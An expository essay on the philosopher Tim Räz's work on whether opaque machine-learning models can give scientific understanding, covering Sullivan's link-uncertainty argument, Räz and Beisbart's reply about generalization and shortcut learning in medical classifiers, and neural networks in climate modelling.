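# Tim Räz on whether machine learning can yield scientific understanding

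## The question, and Sullivan's argument that opaque models can give understanding

Tim Räz is a philosopher of science at the University of Bern. Much of his recent work is about machine learning and whether scientists can use it to understand the world as well as predict it. A machine-learning program derives its predictions from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The relevant papers are two on climate models, written with Julie Jebeile and Vincent Lam (2020) and with Jebeile, Lam and Mason Majszak (2023); a 2022 survey and a 2024 reply to the philosopher Emily Sullivan, both written with his Bern colleague Claus Beisbart; and three papers he wrote alone, from 2022 and 2024.

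Deep neural networks predict very well, but even their builders understand them poorly. Räz's research project at Bern treats this as a problem for science in particular. Science is supposed to explain phenomena, and according to the University of Bern's *Improving Interpretability. Philosophy of Science Perspectives on Machine Learning*, it cannot do so "if its tools are black boxes". Sullivan thinks this worry is mostly misplaced.

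### How a network learns

In older software the programmer settles every prediction in advance, but in machine learning, according to Beisbart and Räz (2022) in *Philosophy of science at sea*, the creators specify only how the program learns to make predictions. A deep neural network is a mathematical model made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. For example, a network can take the pixels of a photograph as numbers and output a prediction. A large network can have hundreds of millions of weights or more.

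Supervised training uses examples labeled with the right answer, such as photographs of animals labeled "cat" or "dog". The network's weights usually start at random values. An optimization procedure repeatedly compares the network's answers with the labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A network can reach low error on these examples just by memorizing them, so researchers hold back part of the data as a test set and try the trained network on that. If it also does well on these unseen examples, it generalizes.

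A network can do well on the test set without providing a readable account of what it does. Researchers can inspect every weight, but Beisbart and Räz point out that the units interact in such complex ways that their activity is hard to match to features humans recognize in the data.

### Understanding of a model, and understanding with it

In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) divides supervised learning into five parts. The first is a system in the world, S, which here is the animals. The data, D, which researchers sample from S, are the photographs and their labels. A function, F, assigns an output to every input and approximates the relation between photographs and labels in D. The model, M, is the network that computes F. The optimizer, O, is the procedure that adjusts M until F fits D.

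He then classifies explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it. An explanation *of* the model explains F, M or O. Someone who asks why the network took a particular wolf for a dog wants an explanation of this kind. An explanation *with* the model explains D or S using at least one of F, M and O, since otherwise it would be an explanation without machine learning. A zoologist who uses the network to find out how wolves and dogs differ is looking for an explanation with the model.

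Distinguishing what is being explained from what is used to explain it clears up some confusions. Some say that people affected by an algorithm's decision have no interest in its inner workings. Räz replies that they may not want M or O explained for its own sake, but may still need facts about both to find out why F gave its answer.

In these terms, the dispute with Sullivan is about whether a poor grasp of F, M and O limits what scientists can understand about S. Understanding here always means human understanding. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) takes up the separate question of whether the network itself understands anything.

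"Understanding" has two senses that matter here. Explanatory understanding is understanding why something is the case, and it requires grasping a correct or nearly correct explanation. Objectual understanding is understanding a subject area by grasping how its parts are related, and Beisbart and Räz note that it may not require an explanation. For example, a birdwatcher may know which species visit the garden in which months, which ones arrive together and which avoid each other. She then has objectual understanding of the garden's birds, but she has explanatory understanding of the swallows' departure only once she grasps why they leave. Some philosophers require more for explanatory understanding. Henk de Regt holds that it also takes skill, such as being able to see roughly what a theory implies without working through the derivation.

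Explanations also differ in whether they describe what could have produced an event (how-possibly explanations) or what did produce it (how-actually explanations). Suppose a window is broken and there is a playground next door. "A stray ball could have done it" is a how-possibly explanation. If there is a ball on the carpet among the glass, and a child admits to kicking it, the same story becomes a how-actually explanation. Its content has hardly changed, but there is now evidence tying it to this window. Sullivan builds her argument on this kind of change in evidence.

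### Factorials and checkerboards

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity or opacity. She therefore denies that scientists who turn to neural networks are giving up understanding for accuracy, as a common view in the philosophy of science suggests. On that view, simple, idealized models give more understanding than complex, realistic ones. Sullivan does not commit herself to any theory of understanding, but she ties it closely to explanation, because explaining why something happens helps people understand why.

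Sullivan first argues that some ignorance about a model is harmless. A computer can calculate the factorial of 7, which is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, in at least two ways. A recursive routine defines it as 7 times the factorial of 6, and so on down to 1, then does the deferred multiplications on the way back up. An iterative routine keeps a running product and updates it at each step. The two routines work differently but always return the same number. If a climate model has to compute factorials, a climatologist can use it to explain a weather pattern without knowing which routine the programmer chose. Sullivan calls this an implementation black box, meaning that we know what function a part of the model computes but not how it computes it. She grants that implementation sometimes matters for questions about the program itself, as when a programmer prefers the iterative version because they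 need to inspect the calculation midway.

The argument relies more on the next example, a model of residential segregation that Thomas Schelling published in 1971. The model can be run with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard, where each coin stands for a resident and each empty square for a vacant house. If more than 70% of a resident's neighbours are of the other kind, the resident moves to the nearest empty square, and the process repeats until nobody wants to move. The board ends up segregated, although every resident would have been content if 30% of their neighbours were of their own kind.

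One learns the same thing about segregation whether one runs this on a checkerboard, a Go board or a computer. Following individual moves does not help. The order in which the coins move changes from run to run, and the modeller cannot foresee the final pattern in detail, but the explanation depends on the overall clustering, not on the path of a particular coin, such as coin 267 in Sullivan's example.

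Evidence about real cities does make a difference to what the model explains. In 1971 Schelling had a how-possibly explanation, which showed that mild preferences could produce segregation without any institutional racism, but nobody had shown that they actually did. About twenty years later W. A. V. Clark tested the model empirically and found limited evidence that such preferences are among the actual causes. If institutional racism or individual prejudice had turned out to account for all segregation, the model would have explained none of it, even though its rules would have been the same. Sullivan adds that the model is still needed once there is such evidence, because it lets people see why a population with these preferences is likely to become segregated.

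### From Schelling to neural networks

Sullivan sets a limit on how little we can know about a model and still use it to explain something. If all anyone knew about Schelling's model was that mixed boards go in and clustered boards come out, it would be hard to explain anything with it. The same is true of a sealed box that computes factorials if its user does not know what a factorial is. So Sullivan has to show that neural networks are not black boxes at this highest level.

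She gives two reasons. First, modellers know a lot about how a network was built. They choose the number of layers, the functions inside the units and the training procedure, they use established techniques to keep the network from fitting quirks of the training data, and they rely on statistical theory about when success on a sample will carry over to new cases. Second, they can examine the trained network. A saliency map, for example, marks the regions of an image that most influenced the network's answer. With tools like this, modellers can detect and reject a classifier that distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Sullivan concedes that such maps are approximate and leave many dependencies hidden, but she thinks they give enough high-level knowledge "to open the door to understanding the phenomenon".

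Sullivan's argument depends most on this step, and it fits the earlier examples only loosely. Schelling wrote his rule himself and could state it in a sentence, whereas nobody writes the rule that a trained network follows. Sullivan acknowledges this difference. She notes that modellers have no direct control over the weights and cannot interpret why training settled on them, but she counts this as another implementation black box, deeper than the factorial routine but not different in kind. Räz and Beisbart reject that classification.

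### Three networks, one level of opacity

Sullivan's main evidence is a comparison of three networks that she says are equally opaque but give different amounts of understanding. She judges link uncertainty to be lowest for a melanoma classifier, higher for a model of patients' medical records, and highest for a model that classifies sexual orientation from faces.

To build the melanoma classifier, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, 2017) took a network that others had trained on about 1.28 million everyday images and trained it further on 129,450 clinical images of skin disease. On images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, it performed on a par with at least 21 dermatologists. Sullivan argues that medicine already has extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance to cancer, and that doctors decide on a first intervention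 largely by looking. Because the network works on the same visible features, doctors can use it to explain why a particular mole deserves a biopsy, and it may turn up new visual patterns for them to investigate. She notes that the training images showed mainly white skin, which makes the network unreliable on other skin tones. In her view, this limits the population for which the network gives doctors understanding, but does not eliminate that understanding.

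In *Deep Patient*, Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) built the medical-records model of the same name. They fed a network the unlabelled records of roughly 700,000 patients at Mount Sinai in New York and had it compress each patient's records into 500 numbers. A random forest, a more conventional method, then learned from labelled cases to predict 78 diseases from those numbers. On 76,214 test patients, accuracy was 15% higher than with the raw records. Sullivan cites this figure, but the gain over the best rival compression method was much smaller, with accuracy of 0.929 against 0.891.

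Sullivan allows that deep patient answers how-possibly questions, for instance how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from past records alone. It does not explain why a patient fell ill, or why certain entries in a record go together with a disease. She attributes this to a lack of evidence connecting the model's patterns to causes, rather than to the model's opacity, since medicine itself does not know why many of these diseases develop. The model also did badly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy to predict. Miotto and colleagues had recorded how often a patient took a laboratory test but not the result, and because doctors screen for this kind of diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of testing did not show who had it. Sullivan infers that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, which are a proxy for disease. Clinical trials or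 long-term studies of the patterns it finds could reduce the uncertainty, and on her view scientists could then explain disease with the same opaque model.

The example at the far end is a network that Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published in 2018. They trained it on dating-site photographs of white Americans who had stated their sexual orientation. Given five pictures each of two people, one gay and one straight, it told them apart in 91% of cases for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that traces sexual orientation to hormone exposure before birth and predicts gender-atypical faces in gay people. Sullivan replies that the network also tracks grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones, and that much of the existing evidence counts against the theory or against facial features depending on orientation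 at all. In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang report that two other teams have replicated the result on independently collected data. The replications make the predictions more credible but don't show which features produce them, so they add little support for the link to hormones.

Sullivan concludes from this ranking that something other than opacity governs how much understanding a network gives. The comparison does support the importance of the link. It is weaker evidence that opacity is harmless, because Sullivan treats opacity as the same in every case, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if it varied. Even treating it as the same is a rough judgement, since she has no measure of opacity, and deep patient, with its unlabelled training and its random forests on top, is built rather differently from a single image classifier.

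Sullivan also considers the objection that once scientists have evidence for the link, the evidence provides all the understanding and the model adds nothing. The objection is strongest for the melanoma classifier, because so much of the relevant knowledge predated the network. She replies that people still need the model to explain the phenomenon, as they do with Schelling's model, and that even if models are temporary tools, scientists would not have to understand them better to understand the phenomena better. She accepts that some networks, such as those that only read handwritten digits, may have no explanatory question to answer, which would limit understanding for a reason other than opacity.

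Räz and Beisbart split Sullivan's position into two claims, using names that are not hers. The Negative Thesis is that scientists who want to understand phenomena with machine learning models do not need to understand how the models work any better than they currently do. The Positive Thesis is that the models must be suitably linked to the phenomena. Some of Sullivan's own sentences go further than the Negative Thesis, such as "model simplicity and transparency are not needed for understanding phenomena". Räz and Beisbart argue against the weaker Negative Thesis, because if it fails, the stronger claim fails too, and they do not challenge the Positive Thesis.

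## Digit recognition and medical prediction: Räz and Beisbart's reply

Räz and Beisbart reply to Sullivan in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (published online in August 2022 and in print in 2024). They argue that the Negative Thesis fails if understanding a phenomenon means being able to explain it. They criticize her comparison of networks with factorial routines and her reliance on saliency maps, but their main objection is that scientists do not know why networks predict well.

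### Digits and factorials

A climatologist can ignore how a factorial routine works because she knows which function it computes. Räz and Beisbart deny that scientists know this about a network. Their example is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 labelled images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, and Räz and Beisbart assume that each pixel is either black or white to keep the counting simple. A classifier is then a function from images to the digits 0 to 9. Some networks classify more than 99% of the test images correctly.

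Two functions in digit recognition might correspond to the factorial. One is the true classifier, which gives each image the label that a competent reader would give it. You can compute the factorial of any number from a one-line rule, but nobody has such a rule for the true classifier. People have written down its values only for the labelled images, out of 2^784 (about 10^236) possible images. Only a tiny fraction of the possible images look like digits, but Räz and Beisbart note that even these are far too many to label by hand.

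The other candidate is the function the trained network has learned. Anyone can find its value for a given image by running the network, but the function is too complex to grasp as a whole, and researchers sometimes cannot predict how a small change to the image will change the output. They know the function approximates the true classifier, but this does not help much when they have no description of the true classifier either.

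Räz and Beisbart find the same problem in the comparison with Schelling's checkerboard. Someone who knows Schelling's rule can reason about how the board will change, whereas the rules a network learns in training involve too many parameters for anyone to summarize.

Digits are a slightly awkward example for this argument, because any literate person can check a network's answer by looking at the image. In that sense people do know the true classifier, one case at a time, but they lack a rule to reason with. The argument is stronger for melanoma, where checking a single answer can require a biopsy.

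### What saliency maps leave out

Sullivan also relies on saliency maps to give modellers high-level knowledge of a trained network. Räz and Beisbart define such a map as a gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the network's output would change if that pixel changed a little. The map is local, because it describes the network's behaviour around one image, and linear, because it replaces the learned function there with a straight-line approximation. A dark pixel in the centre may count towards an "8" in one image and against it in another. Researchers could generalize from many maps, but Räz and Beisbart reply that this might take a huge number, and that each would have to be reliable.

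They also doubt that saliency maps are reliable, and cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which proposed two tests. One replaces a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer, and checks whether the map changes. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels and compares the two networks' maps. A map that stays the same in either test cannot be showing what the network learned from the data. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps looked convincing mainly because they traced the edges in the picture, which a simple edge detector does without any training.

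However, the plain gradient, which is the kind of map Räz and Beisbart define, passed both tests. The tests are also disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version. The randomization tests are therefore evidence against particular methods. The stronger objection is that even a correct map covers only one image. Stable maps don't settle the matter either. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, a recent study of skin-lesion classifiers, found that the maps were highly stable under small disturbances for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

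### What counts as understanding

Sullivan could accept most of this and reply that scientists still know enough about networks to understand phenomena with them. Räz and Beisbart therefore ask what scientists gain from networks on her account. Their answer is prediction, how-possibly explanation and heuristic help.

Prediction is necessary for explanation, because a model that cannot reproduce a phenomenon cannot explain it, but it isn't sufficient. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. How-possibly explanations come closer, but the mechanism they describe may have played no part in what happened. Räz and Beisbart add that deep patient, the medical-records model Sullivan discusses, does not even supply a how-possibly explanation of schizophrenia. It shows how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from records, but not what could cause it. Heuristic help, such as pointing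 researchers to a pattern worth studying, requires even less, since an inaccurate model can still suggest a good idea.

If "understanding" covers achievements like these, the Negative Thesis is true but weak. Räz and Beisbart say the thesis is false if understanding requires something close to a how-actually explanation. They think this more demanding reading is the right one, because Sullivan herself ties understanding to explaining why, and because many philosophers count explanation among the basic aims of science.

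Räz and Beisbart concede that networks can give some objectual understanding. A network can establish correlations or add to what people know about a domain, much as sorting animals into species improves our grasp of the living world without explaining anything. The Negative Thesis is much more plausible for this kind of understanding.

This leaves Sullivan a reply, because she expects the how-actually explanations to come from further evidence about the link, not from the model as it stands. To refute her, Räz and Beisbart have to show that the opacity itself hinders such explanations.

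### Why networks generalize

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists do not sufficiently understand why networks generalize.
2. So a network that predicts well may do so for the wrong reasons, by relying on artifacts or spurious correlations in its data.
3. A network that succeeds for the wrong reasons does not provide a how-actually explanation.
4. So scientists cannot take a network's success as a sign that it provides one, and their explanatory understanding with it is limited.

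At one point Räz and Beisbart put the second step more strongly and infer from this ignorance that at least some networks are in fact successful for the wrong reasons. That doesn't follow from ignorance alone, but their argument requires only the weaker claim that some networks may be successful for the wrong reasons.

For the first step they rely on an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. Zhang and colleagues trained an image network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They switched off two common guards against overfitting. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, leaving no pattern to learn, the network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images but scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would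 give. When trained on the true labels, the same network again reached 100% in training but got 85.75% of the test images right. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted about a million random labels with 95.20% accuracy.

Classical learning theory has no good explanation for why these networks, which can evidently memorize a whole data set, don't just do that when the labels are real. The theory puts an upper bound on the gap between training error and error on new data by measuring how flexible the whole family of available functions is, and that bound has to hold whatever the labels are. With random labels the gap was about 90 percentage points, so the bound can't be any lower than that for the true labels, where the gap was only about 14 points.

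Theorists have made progress since, and some deny that there was ever much of a puzzle. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points to an older type of bound, which assigns each function a weight P before training. With probability at least 1 − δ, for n training examples:

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The size of the family does not appear in this formula. If simple functions get more weight, the bound is tighter the further one can compress the trained network. As an invented example, suppose a network learns from a million examples and compresses to 10 kilobytes. With δ at 5%, the last term is about 0.17, so the error on new data is at most 17 percentage points above the training error. If the network compresses only to a megabyte, the term exceeds 1 and the bound is useless. Wilson reports informative bounds of this type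 for models with billions of parameters.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, reply that such accounts leave an "explanatory gap". The bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be simple by the chosen measure, and this assumption about the problem itself needs explaining. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good generalization the way the classical theory does for whole families of functions.

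Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, distinguish directions in which training changes a network's outputs from directions in which it has no effect, and prove that error left in the second kind cannot affect predictions on any test set. They use this to explain how a network can fit noisy labels without harm. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a full theory to emerge but say that understanding "remains primitive" for now. Räz and Beisbart's 2022 assessment that there was progress but no agreed answer is still fair.

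### Asthma and pneumonia

Räz and Beisbart take their example of success for the wrong reasons from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the mid-1990s a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the programs learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

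Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of them with asthma. All the asthmatics went to intensive care, and 50 (5%) died. The other 9,000 received ordinary care, and 990 (11%) died. A model trained on these records learns that asthma roughly halves the risk of death. It will also do well on a test set from the same hospital, because the asthmatics in that set went to intensive care too. Now suppose that 20% of asthmatics would die without intensive care. If the hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, 200 of the next 1,000 asthmatics would die instead of 50. Even if nobody acted on the model, it would be wrong as an explanation of why asthmatics survive, because their lower death rate came from intensive care, not from asthma.

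Räz and Beisbart introduce this as a concrete case of a network that succeeds for the wrong reasons, but a rule-based learner revealed the pattern. Logistic regression, which gives each feature one visible weight, learned it too. Much later, Caruana and colleagues found it again with a model that adds up separate, readable curves for each feature and a few pairs of features. Nobody observed it in the neural networks; the researchers inferred that if the rule-based system had learned the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". The inference is reasonable, but the case is weaker evidence about networks than Räz and Beisbart's wording suggests.

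In another respect, the case supports Räz and Beisbart better than they say. The neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, and the researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem. They rejected the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned. This caution looks justified in hindsight. In the abstract of a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that the readable model also linked chest pain and heart disease to lower risk. He believes that the old network had learned this too, but nobody knew because the rule-based system had produced no such rules.

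### Is this just link uncertainty?

A defender of Sullivan can say that the asthma problem is a textbook case of link uncertainty. The model found a correlation, but the researchers lacked evidence about how that correlation relates to the causes of death. On this view, they needed to know more about hospitals rather than the model's inner workings.

Räz and Beisbart reply to this objection that researchers do not fully know which features a network picks up or how it combines them. They count this as ignorance about the model, since it concerns how the model behaves for any input. They also claim that ignorance about the model and ignorance about the link cannot be cleanly separated. Evidence about the link usually improves understanding of the model, and a better understanding of the model can reduce link uncertainty for someone who already knows something about the phenomenon. If so, Sullivan's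 Positive Thesis undermines her Negative Thesis, because establishing the link will often require a better understanding of the model.

The pneumonia case bears this out. To discover the problem, someone had to know that asthmatics go to intensive care and find out that a model used asthma as a sign of low risk. The fact about intensive care was available all along, but nobody could apply it until a readable model showed how asthma was being used. Schelling's model never posed this difficulty, since everyone could read its rule. But the reply doesn't show that the two kinds of ignorance always go together. A clinical trial, for example, could show that asthmatics need intensive care without anyone examining a model.

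### Would a theory of generalization help?

Räz and Beisbart have in mind the kind of understanding that theorists would gain by proving an upper limit on a network's error on new data. With such a proof, scientists could pick out the networks that do well even in the worst case, and these would probably not rely on spurious correlations.

This is the weakest part of their argument. Sterkenburg and colleagues say the classical theory crucially assumes that training data and new data come from the same distribution, and Wilson's bound also concerns the average error on data of the same kind. "Worst case" here covers bad luck in drawing the sample, but not a change in how hospitals treat asthmatics. In the invented hospital above, the model would easily satisfy such a bound, because asthma goes with survival there as long as the hospital keeps treating asthmatics the same way. A model using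 any other shortcut that works throughout the data would also satisfy it.

Image data contain shortcuts like this. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on skin diagnosis, describes an experiment in which Bissoto and colleagues erased the lesion from every image and trained a classifier on what was left. The classifier still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists. We would learn nothing about skin cancer from a correct proof that this classifier generalizes.

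So scientists could solve the puzzle about shuffled labels and still not know whether a network succeeds for the right reasons. For that, they need to know which features that network uses. Räz and Beisbart allow that someone might understand why one network performs well without a general theory. They say that even this would be enough to counter the Negative Thesis, provided that it improves what scientists can understand with that network. The argument is more convincing in this form, and researchers have since tested it on the kind of network that Sullivan considered her best case.

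### What melanoma classifiers rely on

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five skin-lesion classifiers. One was a reproduction of the "dermatologist-level" classifier that Sullivan discusses, trained on the original data. For each classifier, they trained an image generator to alter a photograph just enough to change its classification. This produced pairs of similar images, one classified as benign and the other as malignant. Two dermatologists then examined thousands of images, without knowing which was which, and recorded how the images in each pair differed.

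The most frequent difference for every classifier was darker pigmentation of the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. This supports Sullivan's claim that the network uses the same visible features as doctors. But the classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of colour balance directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. A pinker tint made the reproduced classifier's verdicts more benign and a smartphone app's more malignant. None of the five classifiers did well on the one data set new to them all. The researchers think saliency maps would probably have missed most of these effects, because a map shows where in an image the network is sensitive, and pigmentation and tint can spread over the whole image.

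Sullivan based her low estimate of link uncertainty on medical knowledge, but the audit shows that this knowledge covers only part of what the network responds to. Finding that out required a close study of the network. Sullivan could call the audit new evidence about the link. It also provides a better understanding of the model than anyone had when she wrote, and according to the Negative Thesis, scientists don't need such understanding.

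Audits can go wrong as well. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) built an image generator with a separate control for each of seven features on a diagnostic checklist. They first tried it on classifiers that they had trained to detect one known feature, and the audit failed the test that they had fixed in advance. They traced the failure to the test classifiers, whose training images differed in other features besides the intended one. With better-matched images, the audit identified the right feature for all 16 classifiers, while their version of a widely used alternative did so for 11. They then turned to melanoma classifiers. Raising the pigmentation control increased the melanoma score in all 21 that they report on, across two training data sets. But the same control also added a blue-whitish veil,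 another item on the checklist, and it changed the veil more than the pigmentation. A doctor therefore cannot tell from the audit which of the two features a classifier responds to.

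## Neural networks inside climate models: understanding as a matter of degree

In *Understanding Climate Change with Statistical Downscaling and Machine Learning*, published two years before the reply to Sullivan, Jebeile, Lam and Räz (2020) compare neural networks with a statistical method that climate scientists were already using. They argue that understanding comes in degrees and that both methods involve a similar trade-off, because they improve a model's fit to observations but weaken understanding in other respects.

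Understanding matters in climate science partly because nobody can check a projection for 2080 against observations. A good fit to past weather is not enough, since modellers may have adjusted the model to produce it. To judge whether the model will still be reliable in a warmer climate, they need some idea of why it succeeded in the past.

### Five criteria

Jebeile and colleagues don't offer a general theory of understanding. They use five criteria, and a model can meet each of them to a greater or lesser extent:

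- Intelligibility is how well scientists can anticipate what the model will do. Climate models are too complex to work out in one's head, so scientists change an input or a parameter, run the model again and look at the result. The more what-if questions they can answer this way, the more intelligible the model.
- Representational accuracy is how well the model captures the relevant physical processes.
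- Empirical accuracy is how closely the model's output matches observations.
- Physical consistency is agreement between the output and background knowledge, including laws such as the conservation of energy.
- Knowing the domain of validity means knowing under which conditions the model is reliable. A model with a narrow domain can still give some understanding if its users know where the domain ends.

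These criteria overlap, and Jebeile and colleagues use this in a brief remark against Sullivan, whose paper had appeared online in 2019. They reject as inaccurate her claim, which Räz and Beisbart later named the Negative Thesis. If a tiny change in the input makes a model's output jump, the real atmosphere may be that sensitive, or the jump may be an artefact of the model. Scientists who have experimented with the model can better tell which, and the answer affects how much they should trust the model's fit to the data. Sullivan could still count such experiments as evidence about the link between model and world, so the remark is only a first step towards the later argument.

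### Quantile mapping in the Swiss climate scenarios

Global climate models divide the atmosphere into cells roughly 100 km wide, so an Alpine peak and the valley below it can fall into the same cell. The Swiss climate scenarios CH2018 therefore feed the output of global models into regional models with finer grids. A statistical method called quantile mapping then corrects the regional output and carries it down to single weather stations or to a 2 km grid. For daily mean temperature at a station, it works like this:

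1. Collect the temperatures that the station measured from 1981 to 2010 and those that the regional model simulated for the same period. CH2018 did this for 85 stations.
2. Rank both sets and match them by rank. As an invented example, suppose the median day is 8 °C in both, but the day that is warmer than 90% of the others is 18 °C in the model and 20 °C at the station. The correction is zero at 8 °C and +2 °C at 18 °C.
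3. Apply the same corrections to the model's future temperatures. Whenever the model gives 18 °C, the scenario gives 20 °C.

In symbols, a simulated temperature x becomes F_obs⁻¹(F_mod(x)), where F_mod(x) is the share of simulated days in the reference period that were no warmer than x, and F_obs⁻¹ gives the measured temperature with the same share. The third step assumes that the model's errors will not change as the climate changes.

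The correction can also change the amount of warming. In the invented example, the ten degrees between 8 °C and 18 °C in the model become twelve degrees at the station. If the correction grows evenly over that range, 2.5 °C of warming from the median becomes 3 °C. This increase is an improvement if the model underestimates warm conditions, but it could also be a side effect of matching the spread of daily temperatures.

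In the CH2018 climate scenarios, quantile mapping tends to amplify warming high in the Alps and dampen it in the valleys. The scenarios' technical report found no straightforward physical reason for this. *Spatial artefacts in distributed quantile-mapped climate scenarios*, a 2018 conference abstract, describes the pattern as a possible statistical artefact.

CH2025, the successor to CH2018, has the same problem. In *Documentation of the localized Climate CH2025 datasets*, Herrmann, Kotlarski and colleagues (2026) report that quantile mapping still tends to overestimate warming at high elevations during parts of the year, and that nobody can fully test the assumption of constant errors. Because the method corrects each variable separately, the minimum temperature on some simulated days is higher than the maximum.

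### A network in place of cloud models

Clouds are much smaller than the cells of a global model, so modellers usually represent their combined effect with a simplified scheme called a parameterization. Much of the disagreement between climate models comes from these schemes. Embedding a small cloud model in every cell represents clouds more faithfully, but it takes a lot of computing time.

Gentine, Pritchard and colleagues (2018), in *Could Machine Learning Break the Convection Parameterization Deadlock?*, trained a network to imitate such embedded cloud models. They simulated two years on a planet covered entirely by ocean, with 8,192 cloud models, and saved the data every 30 minutes. Each example pairs 124 numbers describing a column of air, including its temperature and humidity at 30 heights, with 120 numbers for how fast clouds, turbulence and radiation heat or moisten the air at those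 heights. They trained the network on about 140 million examples from the first year and tested it on the second.

The network reproduced the main patterns of heating and moistening. It did worse near the surface, where its predictions were too smooth. In a preliminary test it ran ten times faster than the cloud models. However, the network was not guaranteed to conserve energy and moisture. Gentine and colleagues thought this might be acceptable for a weather forecast, but not for climate prediction.

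In this experiment, Gentine and colleagues trained one network for all 8,192 columns and did not yet let it interact with the global model. Jebeile and colleagues incorrectly report that 8,129 networks replaced the cloud models and ran inside the global model.

### The scores

The table gives Jebeile and colleagues' assessment of the two methods on the five criteria. They compare CH2018 with climate modelling without the statistical step, and the network with the cloud models it imitates.

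| Criterion | Quantile mapping in CH2018 | Network of Gentine and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Lower, because answers to what-if questions may be statistical artefacts | Lower, perhaps by more, because small changes to the input can cause unexpected errors |
| Representational accuracy | No gain, because the correction ignores the local processes behind the errors | Lower, because the network replaces physical equations |
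| Empirical accuracy | Higher, because the method moves the output towards observations | Higher with qualifications, because similar predictions become affordable for longer periods |
| Physical consistency | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed, especially for energy and moisture |
| Domain of validity | Hard to determine, because the errors may change with the climate | Hard to determine, and networks are very sensitive to new conditions |

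Both methods improve empirical accuracy but meet the other criteria somewhat less well. Jebeile and colleagues conclude that machine learning does not differ categorically from older statistical techniques, and that neither causes an overall loss of understanding. They add that losses on individual criteria may still matter. Both methods do worse on what they call the "physical (and explanatory) criteria", and scientists who understand the processes less well have less reason to trust a projection. This fits Räz's later view that networks can predict well without giving scientists explanations.

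The network's score for empirical accuracy is too high. The criterion concerns agreement with observations, but the network was tested on a simulated planet covered by ocean, for which there are no observations. Gentine and colleagues showed that their network agreed with another simulation and ran faster, but they had not yet tried the longer runs that are supposed to improve accuracy.

Quantile mapping keeps the regional model's equations and corrects the results afterwards, whereas the neural network removes equations. Jebeile and colleagues acknowledge that they compare each method with a different baseline. They show that both methods can cause the same kinds of loss, but they have no scale for any of the criteria, so they cannot show that the losses are similar in size.

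### Do the clouds need physics?

In *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?*, Kawamleh (2021) takes the losses more seriously. Her main example is a follow-up study by Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine, also from 2018, in which a network did run inside the global model. It reproduced the average climate well and roughly conserved energy. It also ran stably with seas up to 3 °C warmer than in training, but at 4 °C of warming the tropical rain belt blurred and unrealistic patterns appeared.

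Kawamleh blames this failure on the fact that the network does not represent physical processes. Conventional parameterizations rest on physical assumptions that scientists can test separately. One common assumption was that cumulus clouds form only when the atmosphere is unstable in a certain way. Observations then showed less convection where instability was greater, which gave scientists a reason to put less trust in models that relied on it. A network contains no such assumptions, so scientists have to rely mainly on how well its output fits the data. This fit is weak evidence, because modellers tuned parts of the cloud model to observations before they trained the network to copy it. Kawamleh concludes that representing processes adds "significant and irreducible value" to the reliability of predictions.

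She lists four studies of machine learning and marks them all as failing to generalize, but one had more encouraging results. O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) used random forests, which combine many decision trees, to represent convection. Their model failed to capture climate change when they trained it only on the baseline climate, but it succeeded when they trained it on a warmer climate, with or without the baseline data. A random forest contains no more physics after training on warm data than after training on cool data. So the missing physics cannot be the whole explanation, and the range of the training data matters too.

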